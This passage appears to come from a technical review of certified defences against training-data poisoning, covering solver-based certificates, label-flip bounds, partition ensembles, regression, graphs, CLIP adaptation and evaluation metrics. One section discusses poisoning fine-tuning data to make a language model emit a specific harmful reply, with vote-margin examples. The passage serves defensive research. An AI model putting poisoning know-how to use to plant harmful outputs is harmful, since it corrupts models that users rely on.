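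Real networks have no such simple formula. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) therefore describes each training step to an optimisation solver as a set of equations and yes-or-no choices. The solver finds the smallest and largest value each parameter can take after the step, which requires solving 2*m* problems per step for a model with *m* parameters.

The paper's small example shows how plain interval arithmetic can give too wide a range. Two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each lie between 0 and 2. The network adds them, subtracts the second from the first, replaces any negative result with zero, and outputs the difference minus the sum. Interval arithmetic puts the output between −4 and 2. No inputs can produce an output of 2, because that would require a sum of 0 and a difference of 2. The solver finds the true range, −4 to 0.

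Lorenz and colleagues tested MIBP-Cert on Two-Moons, a synthetic dataset of points in two interleaved half circles. The attacker could shift every feature of every training point by up to ε. At ε = 0.0001, MIBP-Cert and two interval-based methods, including AGT, all had a certified accuracy of about 83% or 84%. At ε = 0.01, MIBP-Cert's certified accuracy was 81.4%, against 69.0% for AGT and 71.5% for the other method. Larger problems require much more computation. Over the first two training steps, the solver explored 4 branches with batches of 10 and ε = 0.01, but 174,552 with batches of 100 and ε = 0.1.

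The equations can also describe threat models that can't be expressed as a number of changes. In a survey of 714 adults over 50, some people had not answered questions about their mental health. MIBP-Cert allowed each missing answer to take any valid value and proved that 98.6% of the model's test predictions would stay the same. To model people who overstate their mental health, it allowed most answers to be one step worse than reported, and proved that 91.5% of predictions would stay the same. Neither threat model has a budget to increase, so the result is a share of predictions rather than a radius.

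MIBP-Cert is exact within each step, but between steps it keeps only a separate range for each parameter, which discards information about which values can occur together. *Abstract Gradient Training* measures how much this widens the ranges on a similar half-moons dataset, with 128 training examples, a ten-parameter model and one label flip. The solver handled one or more training steps at a time, and the width in the table is the sum of the ten parameter ranges at the end of training.

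| Training steps solved together | Total width | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| none (plain intervals) | 339.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 198.5 | 290 |
| 3 | 79.0 | 54,192 |
| 5 | 52.2 | 54,634 |
| all 14 | 15.3 | 3,240 |

Solving each step exactly removed less than half of the excess width. Most of the rest came from not tracking how the parameters depend on each other from one step to the next. Solving all 14 steps together was also faster than solving three or five at a time, partly because it needed fewer solver runs.

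The researchers checked the tightest bounds by training a model for every possible flip, and each bound matched a value that some flip produced. The certificates still failed to certify a few safe predictions, because no single flip pushes all ten parameters to their limits at once.

### One seed and one data order

All these methods assume that the starting parameters, the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate are the same with and without the attack. Each poisoned example replaces the original in its batch. The attacker may know all of this in advance, including the random seed, but cannot change it.

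The radius therefore applies only to one training run. If a bank retrains its loan model on the same records with a new seed, it has to calculate the radii again, and they may differ. This guarantee is narrower than bagging's, which does not depend on any single run.

The assumption also excludes some ordinary side effects of poisoning. In most training code, inserting a record near the start of a file would shift every later record by one place and change which records share a batch, which the certificate does not cover. AGT can allow for deletions, but only if a deleted record leaves its batch one example short and the other records stay where they were. The certificate also does not hold if the defender uses the poisoned data to choose the learning rate or decide when to stop training, since the attacker could then influence those choices.

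### Exact answers from a single program

In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues wrote the attacker's choices, every training step and the evaluation on test data as one mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A yes-or-no variable for each training example records whether the attacker changed it. Because the program simplifies nothing between steps, solving it completely gives the true worst case.

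Any solution the solver finds that satisfies all the equations is a working attack, since it specifies a poisoned training set and the resulting model. The solver also keeps an upper bound on the damage any attack could do, which is a valid certificate even if the solver stops early. The certificate is exact when the damage from the best attack found equals this bound.

The researchers tested this on Halfmoons, with 100 training points, 40 test points and a linear model on nine features. Within an hour, the solver proved it had found the worst attack only for budgets below six label flips. For larger budgets, it still gave a valid bound. There are about 4 million ways to flip at most four of 100 labels, and more than a billion ways to flip exactly six. For budgets of up to about four flips, retraining the model for every combination could therefore find the worst attack without the solver.

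AGT, MIBP-Cert and similar methods certified 0% accuracy in every setting that Sosnin and colleagues tested. The researchers attribute this to the small datasets, in which each poisoned example has more influence on a training step. All the methods were tested with the same model, data and permitted attacks, so the zeros come from loose proofs, not from attacks that could actually reduce accuracy to 0%. When an incomplete method gives a zero radius, readers should check whether anyone has found an attack.

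Any successful attack, whether or not the solver found it, gives an upper bound on the robust radius, provided it stays within the threat model and still changes the prediction when the defender retrains with the same seed and data order. Narrowing the gap between this bound and the certified radius may require both better certificates and better attacks. On a small iris flower dataset, tighter equations made the solver's certificates improve faster but hardly helped it find attacks. An added search, which swapped a few poisoned examples at a time and retrained the model, quickly found strong attacks and greatly reduced the time needed to prove the result exact.

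The Halfmoons figures are a collective certificate rather than radii for single inputs, because the program searches for the one poisoned training set that causes the most errors across all 40 test points. Computing a pointwise radius requires solving a separate program for each input and budget.

### Exact radii for very wide networks

Label flips are easier to analyse when the network is extremely wide. As a network's layers grow towards infinite width, training it becomes equivalent to a kernel method, a simpler learner that predicts from the similarity between the test input and each training example. The similarity measure, called the neural tangent kernel, reflects how similarly a small parameter change affects the outputs for two inputs. It does not depend on the labels, so an attacker who only flips labels cannot change it.

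LabelCert, a 2025 method, used this equivalence to give the first exact poisoning certificates for such networks. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, it has to solve a hard mixed-integer program and works only with a few hundred training points. Their method, ScaLabelCert, avoids solving this program.

LabelCert uses a support vector machine, a kernel method in which the influence of each training example normally depends on all the labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that if the penalty for misclassified training examples is small enough, every example has the same coefficient, whatever the labels are. With classes labelled +1 and −1, the prediction is then a vote in which each training label is weighted by its example's similarity to the test input.

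Sorting the training labels by their contribution to the predicted class is now enough to find the smallest successful attack. Suppose six labels contribute 5, 4, 3, 2, −1 and −1, for a total of 12. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so the attacker should start with the largest. That flip lowers the total to 2, and flipping the second largest as well lowers it to −6, which changes the prediction. No other single flip lowers the total more than the first, so the exact radius is 1. The same method works for kernel regression, which corresponds to wide networks trained with a squared-error loss, and a multi-class version also gives exact radii.

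For a network of finite width *w*, the certificate is only approximate. The known bound on the difference between the network and the support vector machine holds with high probability and shrinks in proportion to ln(*w*)/√*w*. Widening the network from 1,000 to 1,000,000 units per layer reduces the bound only about sixteenfold. A defender with an ordinary network would have to show that the remaining difference could not change the prediction.

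The networks in the experiments were also simple. Those for CIFAR-10 took trusted image features as input and had one hidden layer with no nonlinear activation, so they could draw only linear boundaries in the space of those features. For one such network trained on all 50,000 labels, ScaLabelCert certified some test images against up to 1,000 label flips.

### Looking inside a partition ensemble

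EnsembleCert, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues introduced with ScaLabelCert, uses the number of flipped labels each classifier can withstand, instead of assuming, as partition voting does, that one flip changes its vote.

Suppose ten classifiers vote 7 to 3 for class A over class B, and A wins ties. B needs three of A's votes to win, so the usual vote formula gives a radius of 2. Now suppose that changing each of the seven votes for A would take 3, 8, 12, 20, 25, 31 and 40 flips. Changing the three votes that need the fewest flips takes 3 + 8 + 12 = 23, so the radius for the same classifiers and votes is 22.

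With more than two classes, the attacker can also move a vote from A to a third class, which narrows B's deficit by one instead of two but may take fewer flips. EnsembleCert finds the combination that needs the fewest flips in polynomial time. In this multi-class case, ScaLabelCert gives lower and upper bounds on the flips needed to change a classifier's prediction to a particular class, and these bounds were close enough that the resulting radii were nearly exact.

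On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000, a difference of 26.5%. Both the proof and the models differ between these two results, and the following table separates the two changes.

| Parts | Training labels per classifier | Proof | Median radius in flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | vote formula | at most 5 |
| 10 | 5,000 | EnsembleCert | 219 |
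| 1,000 | 50 | EnsembleCert | 173 |

The ten classifiers are the same, so the increase from the vote formula's ceiling of 5 to 219 is due entirely to the better proof. The models account for the difference between 173 and 219, because each of the ten classifiers learned from 100 times as many labels. With 1,000 parts, the new proof adds little, because flipping one of 50 labels can often change a classifier's vote, so the old assumption is nearly true.

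The advantage of using few parts also depends on how the classifiers learn. The figures above come from kernel regression with strong regularisation (λ = 100), which limits how much the model can adapt to individual labels. With 5,000 labels per classifier, changing a vote therefore takes many flips. At λ = 0.01, a few flips could change a classifier's vote even when its part was large, and the median grew almost in proportion to the number of parts.

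The 219 flips are also fewer than the best earlier result on this dataset, a published median of 392 for Levine and Feizi's classifiers with 1,000 parts and the old proof. On MNIST, EnsembleCert certified a median of 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200, while Levine and Feizi reported 485 with 1,200. EnsembleCert's medians also cover only correctly classified test images, which tends to make them higher than medians over the whole test set. The 26.5% gain therefore holds for one learner at one setting and does not show that ten parts are generally better than 1,000.

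Mohgaonkar and colleagues also question whether partitioning helps once the proof is good enough. In their tests, a single model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model. On a task with only ones and sevens, one kernel regression model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a number of flips where the best ensemble's certified accuracy was zero.

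For networks of ordinary width, EnsembleCert was combined with AGT. The budget for each part was raised until AGT could no longer guarantee the vote of that part's classifier, which gave a lower bound on the flips needed to change the vote. This certified substantially more CIFAR-10 images than the vote formula, but it took so much computing that it was tried only with a small number of parts and a linear classifier on each.

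## Radii for regression, text, graphs and small adaptation sets

All the methods so far certify that a test input keeps its class label, and nearly all treat the training set as a collection of separate examples. But a model that predicts house prices outputs a number, not a class label. A language model produces a sequence in which each word depends on the words before it, and the examples in a graph are linked. For these cases, researchers have had to redefine what must stay the same, what counts as one change, or both.

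### Regression: staying within a tolerance

In regression, almost any change to the training data slightly alters the prediction, so a radius that required the prediction to stay exactly the same would usually be zero. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) instead certifies that the prediction stays between two limits that the user chooses.

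Their basic method splits the training set as in partition voting, trains a regression model on each part and predicts the median of the models' outputs. To push the median above the upper limit, an attacker has to push more than half of the models above it. The question is then the same as in a vote between two classes, "within the limit" and "above the limit", and the same proof applies. For an odd number *T* of models, the radius in insertions and deletions is

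> *r* = min(*a*, *b*) − (*T* + 1)/2,

where *a* is the number of models at or below the upper limit and *b* the number at or above the lower limit.

Suppose eleven models predict the price of a house, in thousands of dollars, as 180, 186, 190, 194, 197, 200, 203, 207, 212, 218 and 226. The median is 200, which is also the true price.

| Tolerance | Accepted range | *a* | *b* | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
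| 2% | 196 to 204 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 5% | 190 to 210 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| 10% | 180 to 220 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| 15% | 170 to 230 | 11 | 11 | 5 |

Every row uses the same models and prediction, so the radius rises from 1 to 5 only because the tolerance widens. Widening it further would not raise the radius above 5, because the proof assumes that an attacker who controls six of the eleven models can move the median anywhere.

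In their experiments, Hammoudeh and Lowd centred the tolerance on the true value. A prediction outside the tolerance gets no radius, however stable it is, whereas a classifier can have a large radius for a wrong label. A bank valuing a house doesn't know the true price, so it would have to centre the tolerance on the model's own prediction. The certificate would then guarantee stability but not accuracy.

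The researchers allowed errors of up to 15% for house and diamond prices, 3 °C for temperatures and 3 years for life expectancy. They used a percentage for diamonds because prices ranged from $339 to $18,800, and a fixed tolerance would have made cheap diamonds easy to certify and expensive ones very hard.

On about 2,600 house sales in Ames, Iowa, a single model trained on all the data predicted the price to within 15% for 90.4% of test houses. An ensemble of 251 models was certified to do so for 51.8% of houses under any 20 insertions or deletions, and for 15.3% under any 60. An ensemble of 25 models was certified for 82.3% of houses under any one insertion or deletion, but its certified radius could not exceed 12.

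They also tested a model that predicts the median price of the most similar half of the training set. It certified 40.1% of houses at a radius of 80, where the ensemble of 251 certified 0.2%. But it certified only 54.3% at a radius of 1, probably because a median over half the data varies little from house to house.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's main claim is that they can certify half of the test predictions when 1% of the training set changes. That figure comes from a version with a tighter proof and a weaker attacker. For each part of the training set, they retrained the model repeatedly, leaving out one example at a time. If the prediction always stayed within the limit, an attacker would need at least two deletions to change that model's vote. On weather data with 51 parts, this raised the share of predictions certified at a radius of 50 from zero to 76.8%. However, the new radius covers only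 deletions, while the old one also covered insertions.

### Text: from one token to a sequence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* adapts partition voting to this process. The defender fine-tunes a copy of a pretrained model on each part of the data. The copies vote on the first token, add the winner to the text, then vote on the next token. The radius is measured in fine-tuning examples inserted or deleted, and the certificate applies only if nobody has poisoned the pretrained model.

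The paper certifies two properties, stability and validity. Stability means that the output does not change at all, so even harmless rewording breaks it. Validity allows harmless rewording and requires only that an attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia.

Suppose 20 models vote on the first token of a reply to a dangerous request, with 10 votes for "Sorry", 8 for "I" and 2 for "Sure". If ties go to "Sorry" first and "Sure" last, the stability radius is 1, because two switched votes would put "I" ahead. "Sure" wins only if it has more votes than each of the other two tokens. Five switched votes can at best produce a tie, but six can give "Sure" 8 votes against 6 and 6, so its validity radius is 5.

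The formula printed in the paper instead gives the target's vote total when it draws level with the leaders, including any votes it had before the attack. With 12 votes for "Sorry" and 8 for "Sure", it gives 10 as the number of votes an attacker must change, but changing three would make "Sure" win by 11 to 9. The excess disappears if the target starts with no votes. If the experiments used the formula as printed, some of the published validity radii are too large.

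The stability radius of a sequence is the smallest radius of any token in it. If the first three tokens have radii of 8, 3 and 6, the sequence's radius is 8 after one token and 3 after two or three. Adding tokens can lower the radius but never raise it.

The researchers tested this on models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to teach a model which kind people prefer. They split the preference data into 20 parts, so no radius could exceed 10. The table gives the results for OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

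| Poisoned examples | First token certified, plain vote | First token certified, run-off | Average certified tokens, plain vote | Average certified tokens, run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 100% | 6.14 | 8.09 |
| 5 | 70.2% | 96.3% | 1.44 | 3.65 |
| 9 | 45.5% | 62.0% | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Even against a single poisoned example, the guarantee covers only the first six to eight tokens on average, about half a sentence.

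Length affects validity differently, because an attacker who wants an exact harmful sentence has to win the vote on every token. The sentence is therefore at least as hard to induce as its best-protected token. The paper instead uses the radius of the least-protected token, which is safe but smaller. Either way, the certificate covers only that exact sentence, not paraphrases of it.

Voting on every token is slow because all the models must finish one vote before starting the next. The models can instead vote on phrases of several tokens, but their votes may then be split among slightly different wordings. In tests with five-token phrases, later phrases were often easier to certify than early ones, because the models tended to converge on stock refusals.

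### What partial fine-tuning costs

The largest radii in the paper come from a narrower task, in which a model chooses which of 150 software tools to call. The researchers split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a small model on each. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and compared adapting every layer with adapting only the last three.

| Layers adapted | Median validity radius | Correct tool | Time per response on one graphics processor |
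|---|---|---|---|
| all 16 | 249 | 67% | about 150 seconds |
| last 3 | 163 | 54% | about 25 seconds |
| none | no limit | 40% | 0.3 seconds |

Adapting only three layers made responses about six times faster, presumably because the 500 models could share the work of the frozen layers. It also lowered the median radius by about a third and accuracy by 13 points. The paper defines a radius as the smallest number of changes that could succeed, so its 249 is a radius of 248 by the definition used here. The radius in the last row has no limit because poisoned fine-tuning data cannot affect a model that was never fine-tuned.

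The paper also concludes that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, is substantially more secure than DPO. It gives no reason, and its experiments don't isolate the training method. The supervised models chose tools in a 500-way vote, where the maximum radius is about 250, while the DPO models wrote open-ended replies in a 20-way vote, where the maximum is 10. DPO did not always do badly relative to that maximum, since the paper certified 54.8% of OLMo-1B's first tokens as valid against nine poisoned examples. A fair test would train both kinds of model on the same task with the same number of parts.

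### Graphs: labels and links

Cora-ML is a graph of 2,810 scientific papers linked by citations. A graph neural network predicts each paper's topic partly from the papers it is linked to, so an attacker can try to change a prediction by mislabeling papers or tampering with the citations. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* certifies the predicted topic of one paper against either attack or both. Each flipped label and each added or removed link counts as one unit, and redirecting a link counts as two. A joint radius of 10 covers, for example, six flipped labels and four added or removed links.

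A vote gap of 60 certifies 30 changes if each poisoned label or link can affect only one part, but only 10 if it can affect three. The defence assigns each label to a part using its paper's features, such as the words it contains, and each link using the features of the two papers it joins. Each label or link therefore affects only one part, and changing it cannot move any other to a different part. The certificate assumes that the features are genuine, since an attacker who rewrote one paper's features could move all its links at once.

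Partitioning lowers accuracy more on a graph than on a large set of images. With 80 parts, each model learns seven topics from about ten labelled papers, and the ensemble's accuracy is close to 40%, compared with 78.8% for a single network trained on everything. Splitting the links into more than about 50 parts leaves hardly any papers connected.

The researchers therefore generate extra training data separately for each part. To add labels, they spread the known ones along citations to neighbouring papers, then train a network and keep its most confident predictions as further labels. To add links, they connect papers that a network confidently places in the same topic. Each part uses only its own share of the data that might be poisoned, so a poisoned label or link still affects only one vote. With 40 parts and a newer type of network, the extra labels raised certified accuracy against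 label flips from about 20% to over 70%.

A model certified against changed links also has to beat a model that ignores links, because no change to the links can affect the latter. On Cora-ML, a model that ignores links is 74.0% accurate, less than five points below the standard graph network, although a stronger graph network reached 85.1%. On CiteSeer, another citation graph, the model without links beat the standard graph network by 70.4% to 67.5%. Certifying against both attacks at once on the smaller graphs allowed only about ten parts, and the ensembles had almost no certified accuracy even against one change.

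### Small adaptation sets

CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, can learn new classes from a few examples. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces LeFCert, which certifies predictions against poisoning of those examples. Each unit of the radius is one example whose image or label the attacker replaces, while the number of examples per class stays the same.

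On CIFAR-FS, a set of small photographs, LeFCert reached 96% certified accuracy at three poisoned examples. The adaptation set had five classes with ten examples each, so three examples are 6% of the set, or 30% of one class if all three are in the same class. Deep Partition Aggregation's median radius of 9 on CIFAR-10 is 0.018% of the training set. However, the 6% excludes CLIP's pretraining data, all of which LeFCert assumes is trusted.

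LeFCert measures how far the test image is from each example of a class, using CLIP's internal representation. With ten examples per class, it discards the four largest and four smallest distances and averages the remaining two. Suppose the distances to ten cat photos are 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.25, 0.27, 0.29, 0.30, 0.33, 0.36 and 0.40. The middle two average 0.28. If an attacker replaces the three closest photos with very distant ones, the middle two become 0.33 and 0.36, and the average rises only to 0.345. The attacker can also make another class seem closer. LeFCert therefore checks every way of dividing the three changes between the predicted class and a rival, and certifies the prediction if the predicted class wins each time.

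With ten examples per class, an attacker who changes five in one class controls one of the two middle distances. Certified accuracy at five changes was zero on every image dataset tested, so the largest useful radius for this class size is 4.

LeFCert also compares the image and the examples with a text description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", which the attacker cannot change. A similar method without the text certified 72% at three poisoned examples, and partition voting certified 60%. CLIP can classify images from the descriptions alone, which poisoned examples cannot affect. The main comparison omits this baseline, so it doesn't show how much the examples add.

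The 96% comes from only 50 test images, of which 48 passed, so a standard 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 99.5%. In a second test with 500 images, LeFCert again certified 96% at three poisoned examples and 90% at four, but all 500 images shared a single adaptation set.

Another version of LeFCert covers only attacks that move each poisoned image by at most 0.1 in L2 distance. On a subset of ImageNet, it certified 48% of test images at seven poisoned examples, where the basic version and the competing methods certified none. The other methods allow the attacker to replace an image completely, so the radii in that column of Lai and colleagues' table are in two different units and can't be compared directly.

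### Trajectories and clients

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from recorded attempts at a task, and one unit can be a single step or a whole attempt, called a trajectory. If trajectories last up to 200 steps, a radius of 100 steps does not cover even one rewritten trajectory, while a radius of 100 trajectories covers up to 20,000 altered steps. *COPA* (2022), the first framework to certify such agents against poisoning, guarantees either that the agent takes the same action in a given situation or that its total reward stays above a bound. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) uses differential privacy to certify both actions and expected reward, with separate versions for steps and trajectories. It reports limiting the loss of performance to 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned,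 compared with 0.008% for *COPA*. The reward guarantees differ, though, because *COPA* bounds the reward in one repeatable run, while the later paper bounds the average over many possible runs. Its trajectory version adapts a training method from federated learning, where the radius counts users, also called clients, so a radius of three may cover 30 examples or 30,000.

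## Turning radii into a score for a whole test set

A defence tested on 10,000 images has 10,000 certified radii, which researchers have to condense into a curve or a few numbers. The choice of summary can change which defence looks best.

### Curves, medians and averages

The fullest summary is the certified accuracy curve, which plots certified accuracy at every *r* and never rises as *r* grows. The median certified robustness is the largest *r* at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. The average certified radius is the mean radius over all test inputs, with wrong predictions counted as zero.

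Suppose three methods classify the same ten inputs. Method A gets nine right, each with a radius of 10. Method B gets six right, each with a radius of 30, and Method C gets four right, each with a radius of 100.

| Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy at 10 | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Certified accuracy at 30 | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Certified accuracy at 100 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Median certified robustness | 10 | 30 | none |
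| Average certified radius | 9 | 18 | 40 |

A ranks first by certified accuracy at 10, B by the median and C by the average. C has no median because it misclassifies more than half of the inputs, as does Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) with 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10. The rankings differ because A's certified accuracy is highest for budgets up to 10, B's from 11 to 30, and C's from 31 to 100. A is the best choice for a defender who expects at most ten poisoned examples, regardless of its median or average.

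When radii are whole numbers, the average radius equals the sum of the certified accuracies at *r* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is the area under the certified accuracy curve. A correctly classified input with a radius of 30 counts as certified at every budget from 1 to 30, so it adds 30 to the total being averaged. The average therefore gives budgets too large for any attacker the same weight as realistic ones.

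The median has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't reflect most of the curve. If four of A's nine correct inputs had a radius of 1,000 instead of 10, A's average would rise from 9 to 405, but its median would still be 10. If those four had a radius of 0, the average would fall to 5, and the median would still be 10.

All three summaries count an abstention as a wrong answer, which at *r* = 0 favours methods that always output a label. A correct answer with a radius of zero adds nothing to the average, the same as an error.

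Some papers exclude wrong answers instead of counting them as failures, as in the medians reported for EnsembleCert. In the example, the medians over correct answers alone are 10, 30 and 100, so C now ranks first, although it had no median when wrong answers counted as failures.

### The predicted label and the correct label

In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) distinguish robustness from certification. They define the robustness of a labelled example as the smallest budget an attacker needs to make the prediction wrong, so it is zero if the prediction is already wrong. A certificate, however, can protect a wrong prediction. They combine the two in the probability that a random input receives the correct label with a certificate of at least *b*. This is certified accuracy for a whole population instead of a test set.

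They also consider a weaker kind of certificate, which would have to hold only when the predicted label is correct. It is rarely possible to tell whether a prediction is correct, and they note that existing methods already provide the stronger kind. Under their formal condition, an attacker needs a budget of at least *b* to change the prediction, which rules out attacks with *b* − 1 changes, but they describe it in words as protecting against *b* changes.

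Because researchers know the correct labels of their test sets, they can report either the share of predictions that are certified or the share that are both certified and correct. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports both. For 50 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and a budget of five insertions or deletions, 58.6% of all predictions were correct and had a large enough radius to be certified. Another 14.1% were wrong but also certified not to change, which brought the certified share to 72.7%.

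If a paper reports radii and accuracy separately, a reader cannot recover the share of responses that are both correct and certified at a given radius. In the tool-calling experiment in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, the median radius was 248 and the model chose the correct tool 67% of the time. At least half of the responses had a radius of 248 or more, but a reader can conclude only that at least 17% had such a radius and were also correct (50 + 67 − 100). The version that adapted three layers had a lower median radius and 54% accuracy, so the same calculation gives an overlap of at least 4% at that median. The true overlaps may be much larger.

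### What the average rewards

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using the average radius. They study certificates against altered test images, where the model labels many noisy copies of an image. If a share *p* of the copies get the winning label, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where σ is the noise level. They reviewed ten conference papers that customised their models and claimed the best results so far. Seven based that claim on a higher average radius, even though their certified accuracy did not improve at every radius.

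In the simplest example, half of the test images belong to each of two classes. One classifier ignores the image and always predicts the same class, so its vote is unanimous and it is right on half of the images. The other is right on every image and labels 90% of each image's noisy copies correctly. At σ = 1 and with 50 copies per image, the constant classifier has the higher average certified radius, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 copies it falls behind, 0.750 against 0.756. With 200 it leads again, 0.913 against 0.909, and it stays ahead as the number of copies grows. Its average has no upper limit, because more copies allow the defender to prove that *p* is closer to 1.

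The formula also gives more weight to inputs that are already easy. Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to the radius, as much as raising *p* from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues tested whether a training method could exploit this by discarding hard images and concentrating on easy ones. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, their method had the highest average of the seven compared, 0.760, against 0.562 for ordinary training with noise. The average doesn't show that the method correctly classified only 59.3% of images at radius 0, against 68.7% for ordinary training. It was still behind at a radius of 0.25 but ahead from 0.5 onwards, so it did improve robustness at larger radii.

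To see how far the criticism applies to poisoning, we can apply the formulas from earlier sections to the same two classifiers. The table gives their average radii, assuming that the defender knows the vote shares exactly.

| Certificate | Constant classifier, right on half the inputs | Right on every input with 90% of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on the training set, σ = 1 | no limit | 1.28 |
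| Differential privacy, ε = 0.1 | no limit | 10 |
| Bagging, 60,000 examples in subsamples of 30 | 685 | 1,013 |
| DPA, 50 parts | 12.5 | 19.5 |

The criticism applies fully to defences that add Gaussian noise, such as RAB, because their formula for two classes is the same. For example, Cert-SSBD had a slightly higher average than RAB on CIFAR-10 but certified fewer images at a radius of 1.0. Differential privacy has a different formula, but its radius also grows without limit as the vote approaches unanimity.

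The criticism is much weaker for DPA, because each vote that moves from the runner-up to the winner adds one to the radius, whether the vote was close or nearly unanimous. Bagging falls between DPA and test-time smoothing. With the settings in the table, one more percentage point of vote gap adds about 10 modifications to bagging's radius near a tie and about 20 near unanimity, a ratio of about 2. The same ratio can exceed 1,000 for test-time smoothing.

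The average can still mislead even when the radius has a ceiling. If the accurate DPA ensemble won every vote by 37 to 13, its average would be 11.5, below the constant classifier's 12.5. Raising the correct class from 5 votes to 20 also leaves the average unchanged if another class still wins, so improving hard inputs may not raise the score.

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, using the best noise level for each radius. When results are based on different numbers of samples, they suggest publishing the distribution of *p* over the test set, estimated from about 100,000 noisy copies of each image. That many samples is practical when each one is a single prediction by an existing model, but bagging and RAB have to train a new model for each sample.

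### One poisoned training set, many predictions

A certified accuracy curve is computed as if the attacker could poison the training set separately for each test input. But when a single model makes all the predictions, the attacker has to choose one poisoned training set. A collective certificate gives a lower bound on how many predictions stay unchanged, whichever set the attacker chooses.

Ooi's Imperial College London thesis, *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, illustrates the difference with three classifiers and three test inputs. The following example is similar, with two classes and each classifier trained on its own part of the data.

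| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 | Vote for the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | right | right | wrong | 2 to 1 |
| Input 2 | right | wrong | right | 2 to 1 |
| Input 3 | wrong | right | right | 2 to 1 |

One inserted example can change one classifier, and one changed vote can overturn any of the three predictions. Every pointwise radius is therefore 0, and certified accuracy at radius 1 is also 0. But an attacker who changes classifier 1 can overturn only the predictions for inputs 1 and 2, because classifier 1 already votes for the wrong class on input 3. Changing either of the other classifiers also leaves one prediction intact, so one of the three is certain to survive a single insertion, though which one depends on the classifier the attacker changes.

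A collective count is never lower than the pointwise count for the same budget, because a prediction with a large enough radius stays the same under every allowed attack, including the worst one for the whole test set.

### The integer program

Chen and colleagues calculate the worst joint attack with an integer program. For classifiers trained on separate parts, let *A*₁, …, *A*_G record which of the *G* classifiers the attacker controls, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The program is

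> maximise the number of test inputs whose prediction changes, subject to *A*₁ + … + *A*_G ≤ *s*,

where *s* is the attacker's budget in symmetric difference.

For each input, the original winner loses the votes of all controlled classifiers that chose it, and a rival gains the votes of all controlled classifiers that had not already chosen it. The prediction counts as changed if some rival then wins, with ties broken as in DPA. If the attacker can change at most *m* of *M* predictions, at least *M* − *m* stay the same. Counting only the inputs that the ensemble originally classified correctly gives collective certified accuracy, and running the program on a single input gives the pointwise answer.

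The result is exact if changing one example in a part gives the attacker full control of the classifier trained on that part, the same pessimistic assumption as in DPA. But the problem is NP-hard, and on the ten-class image datasets the solver could not finish in the time allowed. Chen and colleagues therefore split the test set into groups, solve the program for each group and add up the losses. The total is a valid upper bound because no attack on the whole test set can damage a group more than the worst attack on that group alone. Larger groups give tighter bounds but take much longer to solve, and groups of one input reproduce the pointwise result. In the toy case, the bound is three lost predictions with groups of one and two with a single group of three.

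### Hash bagging

The program also revealed a weakness in ordinary bagging with a fixed set of classifiers. When a defender draws the subsets at random, some training examples land in several of them, and an attacker can target those examples. With 50 classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, a budget of 5 was enough to reduce the number of certified predictions to zero. The larger radii of Jia and colleagues are consistent with this result because they apply to an ideal vote over all possible subsamples.

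Hash bagging, the alternative that Chen and colleagues propose, limits how many subsets one example can appear in. If the defender wants subsets of about *k* examples from a training set of *n*, a hash function divides the data into *n*/*k* subsets that do not overlap. If the defender needs more than *n*/*k* classifiers, a second hash function divides the same data differently, and so on. Each insertion or deletion affects at most one subset per hash function. At the same budget of 5 on Fashion-MNIST, 93.1% of its predictions were certified pointwise.

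Hash bagging is the same as DPA when a single hash function uses all the data once. Unlike DPA, it lets you choose the number of classifiers and the size of their subsets separately. In Chen and colleagues' tests, though, the certified share was highest when the subsets covered the training set exactly once, as in DPA.

### How large the gap is

Chen and colleagues and Ooi both tested 50 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network. The budgets are in symmetric difference.

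| Budget | Source | Pointwise certified accuracy | Collective certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Chen and colleagues | 58.6% | 61.5% |
| 5 | Ooi | 58.7% | 63.8% |
| 10 | Chen and colleagues | 47.1% | 51.1% |
| 10 | Ooi | 46.3% | 54.3% |
| 20 | Ooi | 19.5% | 24.0% |

At a budget of 10, certified accuracy is below half under the pointwise calculation and above half under the collective one. A "median" read off the collective curve would therefore be at least 10, and one read off the pointwise curve would be lower, even though the model and the votes are the same.

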